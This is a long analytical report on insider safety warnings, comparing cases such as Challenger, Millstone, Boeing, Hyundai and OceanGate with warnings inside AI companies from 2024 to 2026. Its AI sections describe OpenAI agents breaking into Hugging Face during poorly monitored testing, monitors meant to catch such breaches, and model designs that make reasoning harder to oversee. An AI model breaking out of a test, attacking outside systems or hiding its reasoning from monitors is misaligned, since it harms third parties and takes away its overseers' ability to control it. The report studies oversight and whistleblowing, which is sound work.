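The 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end lasted a median of three years, and a quarter of them lasted about eight years or more. These periods include the time before the insider noticed anything, so they can't be used to calculate a lead time. The insiders may have found out late, or they may have found out early and got no response.

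Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and favours famous cases. It also leaves out people who kept quiet. It probably understates the share of whistleblowers who first reported internally, since an employee whose manager fixes the problem doesn't become famous. Beri and Baker describe all the reports as successful, but one of the 30 whistleblowers is David Lochridge, whose complaint about a submersible did not stop it from diving. The sample is better evidence of how well-known whistleblowers behave than of how often warnings work.

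### Five warnings and their dates

Individual cases can show where a warning stopped. Lochridge's is one of five with a good record of dates. The other four involve Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets; George Galatis, a nuclear engineer; Kim Gwang-ho, a car engineer; and Ed Pierson, a manager in an aircraft factory.

| Case | First internal report | First external report | What the authority did | Lead time from the first report |
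|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 31 July 1985, in a memo | 27 January 1986, to NASA managers | Went ahead with the launch | 181 days to the accident |
| Millstone 1 | June 1992 | April 1994, to the nuclear regulator, the NRC | Investigated for almost two years and tightened the licence | No accident |
| Hyundai-Kia | 2015, by Kim's account | August 2016, to the car safety regulator, NHTSA | Investigated, and fined both companies in 2020 | None to the first engine failures; over a year to the wider recall of March 2017 |
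| Boeing 737 | 9 June 2018 | 2019, after the second crash | Had received no warning from Pierson before the crashes | 142 days to the first crash, 274 to the second |
| OceanGate | 18 January 2018 | Early 2018, to the workplace safety regulator, OSHA | Reached no finding before Lochridge withdrew | 5 years and 5 months to the accident |

### Two warnings that stayed inside too long

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. After a cold launch in January 1985, he saw soot that showed gas had got past a seal. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so he suspected that low temperatures gave the gas more time to escape.

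An attempt to form a team to work on the seals "virtually failed" on 19 July, according to a notebook entry that Boisjoly reproduces in the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*. Twelve days later, in a memo to the company's vice president of engineering, he warned of a "catastrophe of the highest order" (Boisjoly 1985, *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund*; quoted in Letters of Note 2009, *The result would be a catastrophe*). His boss stamped the memo "company private", but it had some effect, and the team held its first official meeting on 15 August.

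Boisjoly's colleague A. R. Thompson also raised the problem in a memo published by the Online Ethics Center. He pointed out that some of the long-term solutions would take several years and recommended simple measures to reduce the risk in the meantime, including a thicker O-ring.

Years before the Challenger accident, NASA engineers had judged a joint in the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters unacceptable. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. On the night before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that the forecast cold could lead to disaster. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre, Thiokol executives and Marshall managers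 rejected a delay and did not tell senior shuttle officials about the danger. Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Managers had six months after Boisjoly's memo to ground the shuttle or forbid cold launches, and even after the last warning they had time to wait for a warmer day. But NASA was the customer, the operator and the judge of safety, so the engineers had no independent regulator to call that night. Boisjoly read his memo to the commission on 25 February, four weeks after the accident. Colleagues shunned him, and he left the company.

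Ed Pierson's warning went to people who could have acted on it. He was a senior manager at the factory near Seattle where Boeing builds the 737. On 9 June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff were working out of sequence to meet the schedule, and asked him to halt production. Pierson later told a US House committee that the two men met in July, production continued, and he retired in August.

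A new 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December and to its board in February. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157. He did not contact government agencies until after that crash.

An earlier tip might not have prevented either crash. In both, software that Boeing had added to the MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, but Pierson's warning was about the factory. He suspected poor production had damaged the sensors or their wiring. In the Lion Air case, the faulty sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Ethiopian investigators blamed production defects for the false reading in the second crash, while American investigators thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

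Pierson's concern fits a later accident better. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at the same factory had not put back the bolts that held it in place, though nobody died. His 2018 warning correctly identified a precursor, but an official could not have used it to predict which aircraft or which part would fail.

### Millstone and a regulator that had already seen the practice

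George Galatis worked for Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In March 1992 he was ordering a part for the system that cooled the spent-fuel pool of the Millstone 1 reactor. A spent-fuel pool is a deep tank of water for used fuel rods, which stay hot long after the reactor stops. TIME's *Nuclear Warriors* explains that if the cooling fails, the water can boil, and if the pool drains, the fuel can release radiation over a wide area.

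The plant's safety documents assumed that workers would wait 250 hours after a shutdown before moving the whole core into the pool, but they had sometimes started after 65. Faster refuelling saved about two weeks of downtime, and replacement power cost $500,000 a day, so each early start could save the company about $7 million. Galatis looked for the calculation showing that the pool could take the extra heat and found none.

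Galatis set out the problem in a memo in June 1992 and waited three months for a response, TIME reports. In 1993 a consulting firm agreed with him, and it later warned that the pool could reach 216 degrees Fahrenheit if it lost its main cooling. A second firm also agreed. Northeast then brought in Jim Partlow, a retired NRC official, who spent hours questioning Galatis about his motives before taking his side. In March 1994 Partlow criticised the company for its slow response, according to TIME.

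Eric DeBarba, the vice president for nuclear engineering, saw the matter as a legitimate professional disagreement. He told the magazine that the calculations were too cautious and that staff would have plenty of time to correct any problem with the pool. Still, Galatis's persistence led the plant to move the fuel in stages in spring 1994.

Galatis went to the NRC in April 1994, 22 months after his memo. Northeast had already reported to the NRC, in October 1993, that the pool's cooling might have been inadequate during some refuellings. That report left out at least seven refuellings in which workers had started moving the full core less than 150 hours after shutdown, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999). Based on the company's report, the NRC recorded a minor violation in the same month that Galatis came forward. It later wrote that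 it would have taken stronger action if it had known the full extent. The regulator already had the company's report, but it needed an insider to supply the facts that made the report serious.

TIME reports that the NRC opened an investigation on 6 May 1994, but an investigator did not contact Galatis until four months later. The investigator then discussed the allegations with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the NRC called inadvertent. Galatis said the company downgraded his performance rating and sent his personnel file to its lawyers. DeBarba said he was unaware of any harassment.

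In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC to suspend the plant's licence and refuse the amendment Northeast had requested for refuelling. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996) records that the NRC's inspector general began to investigate after the petition. The NRC granted the amendment on 9 November. It allowed full-core transfers with new safeguards, including a wait of at least 100 hours (NRC, 1995).

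The inspector general's report, *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate*, came out in December, according to an NRC list. Headquarters staff and the inspectors based at Millstone had known that the plant moved full cores, but had not realised that this conflicted with the plant's safety documents. The inspectors often assumed the plant had permission because they had seen the same practice elsewhere, according to a letter from Connecticut congressman Gejdenson (1996) to the NRC's chairman.

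In May 1999, five years after the tip, the NRC ruled that Northeast had shown "careless disregard" for the rules by moving fuel too early without an analysis and by giving the NRC incomplete information. But it did not accept that moving the full core was itself a violation. Northeast had told NRC staff about the practice in 1988, and the NRC had encouraged it for other safety reasons. The pool had never exceeded its temperature limit, because operators had used a second cooling system, although they had no approved procedure for doing so.

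Galatis was right about the missing analysis and the early starts, but the danger was smaller than his petition implied. The new minimum wait of 100 hours was less than half the old figure for a full core. Still, nobody could have known that a shorter wait was safe without the calculations he had asked for. The fault also extended beyond Millstone, as a later NRC review found that nine sites with 15 reactor units had to change their licensing documents or their practices.

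Without him, the NRC would probably have taken years longer to find the violations, though no one can say exactly how long. Safety reports showed that its staff had known of the full-core transfers since at least 1987, and nothing suggests that they were about to object.

### Hyundai's engines and OceanGate's hull

Kim Gwang-ho had worked for Hyundai in South Korea for about 25 years when he saw internal documents about engines that could seize while a car was moving and sometimes catch fire. Hyundai had recalled about 470,000 cars in the United States in September 2015, blaming a manufacturing problem at its Alabama factory. Kim believed that the defect was more widespread and that the company was hiding this. By his account, he first told Hyundai's internal auditors. In August 2016 he flew to Washington and gave documents to NHTSA.

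Hyundai dismissed him that November, accusing him of leaking trade secrets, and reinstated him the next year after a South Korean government commission intervened. In March 2017 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia recalled about 1.2 million more cars in the United States. NHTSA opened an investigation that May into whether the companies had acted too late and recalled too few cars. In November 2020 they agreed to penalties of up to $210 million, of which they paid $81 million up front. A year later Kim received more than $24 million, about 30 per cent of the money paid and the largest share the law allows.

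Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a success. Kim's tip came too late for the first owners whose engines failed, and NHTSA already knew from the 2015 recall and drivers' complaints that something was wrong. But it needed an insider to tell it what the companies knew about the size of the problem. The wider recall came seven months after the tip, but it might have happened anyway, so that interval doesn't show how much time the tip saved.

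David Lochridge's warning left much more time to act. He was director of marine operations at OceanGate, an American company building a submersible, Titan, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 January 2018 he gave the company a written inspection report. According to court papers, he objected that OceanGate had not tested the carbon-fibre hull for hidden flaws, and that the viewport's maker had certified it for only 1,300 metres. The wreck lies about 3,800 metres down. OceanGate dismissed him within days.

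Lochridge complained to OSHA, which protects whistleblowers in several industries. OceanGate sued him that summer for breaking his confidentiality agreement, and he countersued. They settled in November, and he withdrew the complaint before OSHA had completed an investigation. Members of an industry committee on submersibles were also worried, and in March 2018 they drafted a letter urging OceanGate to have an independent body certify Titan.

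Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board. Lochridge had inspected an earlier hull, which OceanGate replaced after it cracked, but his objection to the lack of testing still applied to the new one. The Coast Guard's inquiry concluded in 2025 that the government had missed a chance to step in early by failing to investigate his complaint promptly. Officials would still have had to decide which of them was responsible for a craft that dived in international waters, with passengers whom the company called "mission specialists".

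### Did nobody know, or did nobody act?

In all five cases, someone with the power to act heard the warning before the harm, or before most of it. Managers at Thiokol, NASA and Boeing rejected the warnings they received. Northeast's managers debated Galatis's warning for almost two years, and OSHA did not deal with Lochridge's in time. Only Kim's tip led fairly directly to penalties for the conduct he had reported. On this evidence, warnings failed more often because people did not respond to them adequately than because they never reached anyone who could act.

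But the way the cases were chosen makes this result almost inevitable. Each one involves a person who knew of a danger and said so, which excludes accidents that no one foresaw. A fair comparison would require checking, for every serious accident in an industry over some period, whether anyone had known of the danger.

People can also hear a warning without understanding it. The inspectors at Millstone watched a practice for years without checking it against the plant's documents, and Pierson knew about the factory but not the software. Senior NASA officials lacked information that the managers below them had decided not to pass on.

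Inaction can also keep people ignorant, as another dispute at Millstone shows. An engineer there doubted that a valve would seal properly after 22 years without maintenance, but he had no budget to test it. According to a review released by the NRC (1999), he offered managers two conclusions, one of which let the reactor keep running, and admitted that he was "passing the buck". Managers disputed the more cautious conclusion. It took three years for an engineering firm to test the valve and find its reliability unacceptable, and for plant staff to vote 17 to 1 that the system did not meet its requirements. The review also found that two supervisors' work on safety issues had contributed to their demotions in 1993.

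Two engineers had earlier alerted the NRC to a similar problem with fuel pool cooling at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. In 1993 the NRC sent a notice about it to 35 reactors, including Millstone 1, but did not require them to do anything, TIME reports.

### How these industries differ from AI

Galatis could check the plant's logs against the 250-hour figure in Northeast's own safety documents. AI has few shared technical limits like this. The closest equivalent is a developer's published safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding on large companies. An engineer who reports a skipped test is in much the same position as Galatis. One who thinks a model is too dangerous to release is closer to Boisjoly, who had good reasons to fear the cold but couldn't prove at what temperature the seals would fail.

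Licences matter less than they seem to. Reactor operators and airline pilots can lose their licences for breaking safety rules, which gives them a reason to resist an employer. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, but engineers employed by American manufacturers usually don't need one either, and none of the five relied on a licence to be heard.

AI companies have nothing like the NRC's on-site inspectors, but even such inspectors have limits. At a public meeting during the agency's review of its treatment of whistleblowers, an NRC official acknowledged that the agency could "only observe a fraction" of the work it licensed and would never know as much as the industry's employees. Inspectors can also miss the significance of what they do observe, as they did at Millstone, where they saw the practice. An evaluator based at an AI company could make the same mistake by reading security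 alerts without checking them against the company's safety framework.

Physical evidence helped in most of these cases. Soot on a seal shows that gas got through, and an engineering firm can put a valve on a test bench. AI companies' records are easier to copy than physical evidence, and also easier to destroy. But an official who secures a copy of a model can repeat a test on it hundreds of times, which nobody could do with Challenger's joint. The result would still depend on the tools and network access the model had at the time, so the official would need records of those too.

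The greatest difference between these cases and AI is speed. Millstone refuelled about every 18 months, so Galatis could argue internally for 22 months and still report the same pool at the same plant. At OpenAI, the first known warning sign came only 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. An AI developer may have replaced a model before officials finish checking a tip about it. Lochridge's case suggests that tips about a company's practices would stay relevant longest. His complaint was about how the company tested its hulls, so it still applied after the hull he had inspected was no longer in use. A tip that nobody monitors training runs could likewise still apply after the model that prompted it has been replaced.

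The slower industries did not use their extra time well, though. Thiokol had six months, and OceanGate and the government more than five years.

### Are warnings remembered only after a disaster?

Large organisations produce warnings all the time. After an accident, investigators search the files and find the warning that came true, but nobody publishes the warnings about failures that never happened. A collection of accident case histories will therefore make insiders look better at predicting accidents than they are.

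Suppose a space agency plans 1,000 launches, of which ten would end in disaster. Engineers object to eight of those ten, and to 99 of the 990 that would go well. A historian who studied only the disasters would find that engineers had foreseen 80 per cent of them, but only eight of the 107 objections a manager received, or about 7 per cent, would have been right.

Staff at the Millstone nuclear plant sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) so many complaints that it set up a special group to review how the agency and the company had handled them. The NRC (1996) reported that the vast majority had little significance for safety, though many involved potentially important faults in procedures or quality control, and a few proved significant for safety. This supports the objection that most insider reports matter little for safety. The NRC still concluded that managers had handled concerns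 badly for years, and it ordered the plant's operator, Northeast Utilities, to hire independent overseers.

The objection also weakens some of the five cases more than others. Pierson's email would probably have been forgotten if the two MAX aircraft had not crashed, and its connection with the crashes is uncertain. Galatis's case doesn't depend on a disaster, because the NRC established from the plant's records that he was right about the early starts. Kim's documents showed what Hyundai and Kia had known, regardless of what later happened to the engines. Boisjoly in his memo and Lochridge in his report identified what might fail and why before the accidents, so neither case depends on memory.

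Past success can make a danger look smaller than it is. Shuttles with damaged seals had come home safely, and some managers took this as a sign that the seals could tolerate the damage. DeBarba reasoned in a similar way about a pool that had never boiled. The shuttle programme had completed 24 launches before Challenger's last. If a danger has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster on each launch, there is a 79 per cent chance that 24 launches in a row will pass without one.

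The manager in the example doesn't need most warnings to be right. Delaying all 107 launches would prevent eight disasters but delay 99 launches needlessly, or about 12 for each disaster prevented. That would be worthwhile if a delay meant waiting a few days for warmer weather, and a harder choice if it meant months of redesign. Checking a warning is usually less disruptive than either kind of delay. Northeast could have answered Galatis in 1992 by doing the missing calculation, and OceanGate could have tested the hull.

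## Warnings from inside AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, people inside AI companies have given warnings much like those of Galatis and Boisjoly, mostly to managers and journalists. Some described a fact that an official could check, such as a badly monitored test or a clause in a contract. Others judged that a company was careless, or that the industry was moving too fast. These judgements may be right, but an official can't tell from them which records to demand.

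### E-mails about poorly monitored tests

On 29 September 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman's article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, relied partly on messages the newspaper had seen.

In e-mails, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company then added no security measures. In the full article, which DT Next reprinted, two employees also say that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety.

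The messages are better evidence than a recollection after the attack would be. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it relies on anonymous employees. The reporters also disclose that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told them that the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for safety issues and is strengthening security in research and testing. In the quoted statements, he does not deny that employees sent the e-mails.

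The employees knew about a precursor, but nothing in the article suggests that they foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. They may have written before there was any escape to report. The reporters do not date the e-mails, but if "months" means at least two, the employees wrote by about 11 May, two weeks before OpenAI first saw the agents' messages, as far as is known.

Neither employee is known to have told a regulator. An official who received the same information in May would have had about two months to ask OpenAI which tests ran without adequate monitoring and who had the power to stop them. That might not have prevented the attack, since better monitoring would have helped only if someone had been ready to act on it. OpenAI had at least some monitoring, and staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

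At the end of October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This supports the employees' view that monitoring mattered. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on an attack it had already studied for months, so the monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

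Thirty hours could be enough for a company to stop a test, but it gives a regulator very little time. Even if California's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger had applied, a company that reported at the deadline would have left officials about six hours. A tip in May about missing monitoring would have been much vaguer, but it would have given officials weeks to act.

Lawmakers learned of the employees' e-mailed warnings from a newspaper, seven weeks after they first asked OpenAI general questions about the attack. Representative Greg Casar of Texas led dozens of members of Congress in requesting information on 10 August, and called the company's response insufficient on 2 September, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). In a later letter, lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the warnings.

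In August, The Next Web wrote that no regulator had caught any such incident and that companies had disclosed every one themselves. The second claim gives the companies too much credit, since Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July attack.

Outside security researchers also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention, but they could demonstrate what they had found. In July, researchers at the company Hacktron showed they could break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, first called the lengths they had gone to "pretty sad". He later apologised, and the company paid the researchers $6,500. An employee who complains about missing monitoring can't give such a demonstration until something goes wrong.

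### Three researchers and their outside contacts

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Their concern was also about monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it should not do, as OpenAI's staff did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

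In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged companies to preserve this record. By the summer of 2026, some people in the industry were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt such designs.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes whom the researchers told. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel with about two dozen staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI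 authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages when writing to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

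OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

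The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation for firing them. Each reports a different spoken explanation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although he was the main technical contact for its investigation of the attack. Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail. She replied that she had once needed the access for her work and had asked the company to remove it.

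In a post reprinted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had instead fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

Outsiders cannot yet settle the dispute. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled. Because the messages disappear, the company may be unable to show what the researchers wrote, and the researchers may be unable to prove that it was harmless. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because someone can break a rule by using an unapproved app without revealing a secret, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against its critics.

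In a somewhat similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company had used this as a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. The commentator Zvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did at least tell Aschenbrenner which action it objected to.

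None of the three is known to have reported to an authority. Charlie Bullock, a director at LawAI, says in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that he knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups. Senator Blumenthal, however, heard about Astra through the press. On 9 September, he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had made its newest model even harder to audit (Blumenthal, 2026).

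The researchers' warning was specific enough to check. An official could ask OpenAI to give Astra and an older model the same tasks, and have an independent expert compare how much of each model's reasoning people could read. Nobody has publicly linked an accident to the change, so the warning's lead time cannot be calculated.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter contained 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI is not publicly known to have answered.

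### What staff may tell an outside evaluator

The researchers had also asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules determine whether warnings can go through an embedded evaluator instead of managers or regulators.

In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, except in categories the company considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. An Anthropic engineer therefore has some idea in advance of what is allowed. But the exception for architectures covers the designs that worried OpenAI's three researchers. An engineer could presumably tell METR that a model had begun to write down less of its reasoning, but perhaps not which design change was responsible.

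On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Zvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

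Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an employee can be mistaken and a published report can do a lot of damage. But a warning that Apollo cannot verify might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff, and formal conversations must be recorded. These rules could discourage a nervous engineer from speaking to Apollo.

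Early in December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He said the company had taken the evaluation to cover only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were still going on. Chen said evaluators could see the company's largest training run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and could ask for more. Neither man publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders had little to check.

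Meinke is an insider too, because he learned of OpenAI's conduct through a contract. His complaint shows that an evaluator can object in public before finishing the work, which would be much riskier for an employee. He complained less than three weeks after the agreements were announced, early enough for OpenAI to change the terms before Apollo reported.

### Contracts and tests in 2024

The best-documented early case concerned OpenAI's exit agreements, which threatened departing employees with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports him saying that he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company.

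Anyone could read the agreements, so they were easier to check than his loss of confidence, which was a judgement about the future. After journalists published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that by July, anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August.

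Companies are not allowed to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, so officials could begin by checking the agreements against that rule, without needing to understand AI. But the complaint came too late for anyone the agreements had already silenced, and no penalty is publicly known.

Five senators also questioned OpenAI that summer, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. The senators had also asked whether it would give up other ways to penalise critics, such as barring them from private share sales, but OpenAI only repeated its promise about cancelling equity. Being barred from these sales matters because employees of a private company may have few other chances to sell.

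In 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, according to a letter from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan. Microsoft first denied this, but reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee made the matter public in 2024, more than a year after the test. The claim was specific about the product, the country and the missing approval, so Microsoft could not easily dismiss it as a difference of opinion.

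According to a Washington Post investigation summarised by Press Herald, OpenAI rushed through safety tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet the model's May 2024 launch date, despite employees' concerns about the schedule. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

This is the closest real case to the hypothetical one of the skipped test. Employees knew about the problem before the launch, but the newspaper did not report it until about two months after the launch. An official would have needed the test plan and the times of each test to decide whether staff had merely worked long hours or had skipped part of the testing.

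### Microsoft's image generator and Meta's chatbot rules

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures from fairly innocent prompts. He reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model. He then published an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, and says Microsoft's lawyers told him to remove it. He also wrote to members of Congress in January 2024.

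On 6 March 2024, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. The product was already on sale, so people could use it to make harmful pictures before Jones warned the FTC. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had strong internal channels for them. Within days of press coverage, it blocked some of the prompts Jones had identified.

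Officials could check Jones's claim by typing the same prompts, and journalists did so. He did not need access to company secrets to find the fault, so the case resembles an outsider's bug report, although his job probably made people take him more seriously. His inside knowledge concerned how Microsoft had responded in the three months before he wrote to the FTC.

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that staff had used to decide which chatbot answers were acceptable. The document allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages allowing this mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. A senator opened an investigation the day after Reuters published its story.

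A user could have noticed one bad conversation, but would not have known whether it was a malfunction or company policy. The leak proved that the company had approved such conversations in writing. It came after the rules were already in use, and officials learned of them at the same time as the public. The leaker has never been publicly identified, so outsiders cannot tell how long that person had known about the document or whether they had first complained to a manager.

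### Resignations and general alarm

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term control of AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

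An official would find it hard to check Leike's claim that safety had taken a back seat. But Leike also said that his team was short of computing power, and OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the company's total computing power. The company's records could show how much the team received. A resignation letter may therefore contain a useful tip even if most of it is general.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed the vice president who led its product policy team. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The Wall Street Journal reported the case in February, before the feature had been released. Officials could therefore have read about her concern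 before the harm she feared and asked for the results of OpenAI's age checks, without needing to know why she lost her job.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had been shocked by METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which was already public and concerned a company other than Anthropic. His resignation showed how an expert interpreted public evidence, but it did not necessarily reveal a hidden danger at Anthropic.

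It still had a large effect. Lawmakers took notice, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed a slower pace of development. General alarm can change what politicians are willing to discuss, even without specific claims that an inspector could check.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, he wrote in the Atlantic that the company's culture was broken and that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without taking enough care, according to The Indian Express. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company holds back models or pauses training when it needs to slow down.

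Robinson's central claim is a judgement, but he would know how the drafts of 12 safety reports differed from the published versions. Officials could ask him which launch worried him most, which test was too short and who approved the release. Giving such details in a public essay could expose colleagues or break a confidentiality agreement.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is little reliable evidence on how many AI employees know where to report concerns or expect a fair response. Wilson and colleagues quote survey answers, but these do not show how common distrust is. Because they argue for stronger protection, Wilson and colleagues also have a reason to select answers that support their case. Companies, however, have a reason to describe their own reporting channels as effective.

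Even an honest survey could mislead if only people with strong opinions answered it. Suppose a campaign group writes to 2,000 AI employees, 100 reply, and 60 of them distrust their company's reporting channel. The share among all 2,000 could be anywhere from 3 to 98 per cent, depending on what the other 1,900 think. A better survey would choose employees at random, follow up with those who did not reply, and ask employees separately whether they knew of the channel, had used it and had received an answer.

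After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Wang counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of the staff of frontier developers, implying a total of about 14,000 to 17,000. Many employees were evidently willing to support a general warning together. Reporting a specific fault at one's own company is much riskier, and nobody asked the signatories whether they would do it.

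After the three dismissals, Korbak said that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This claim is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, and frightened employees have reason not to confirm it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had been able to disagree openly until then. Their account suggests that trust in a company can change quickly, so a survey from the spring might have been out of date by October.

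In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only large American AI developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It also offers an anonymous hotline. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required every large frontier developer to have an internal process for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to the person who reported.

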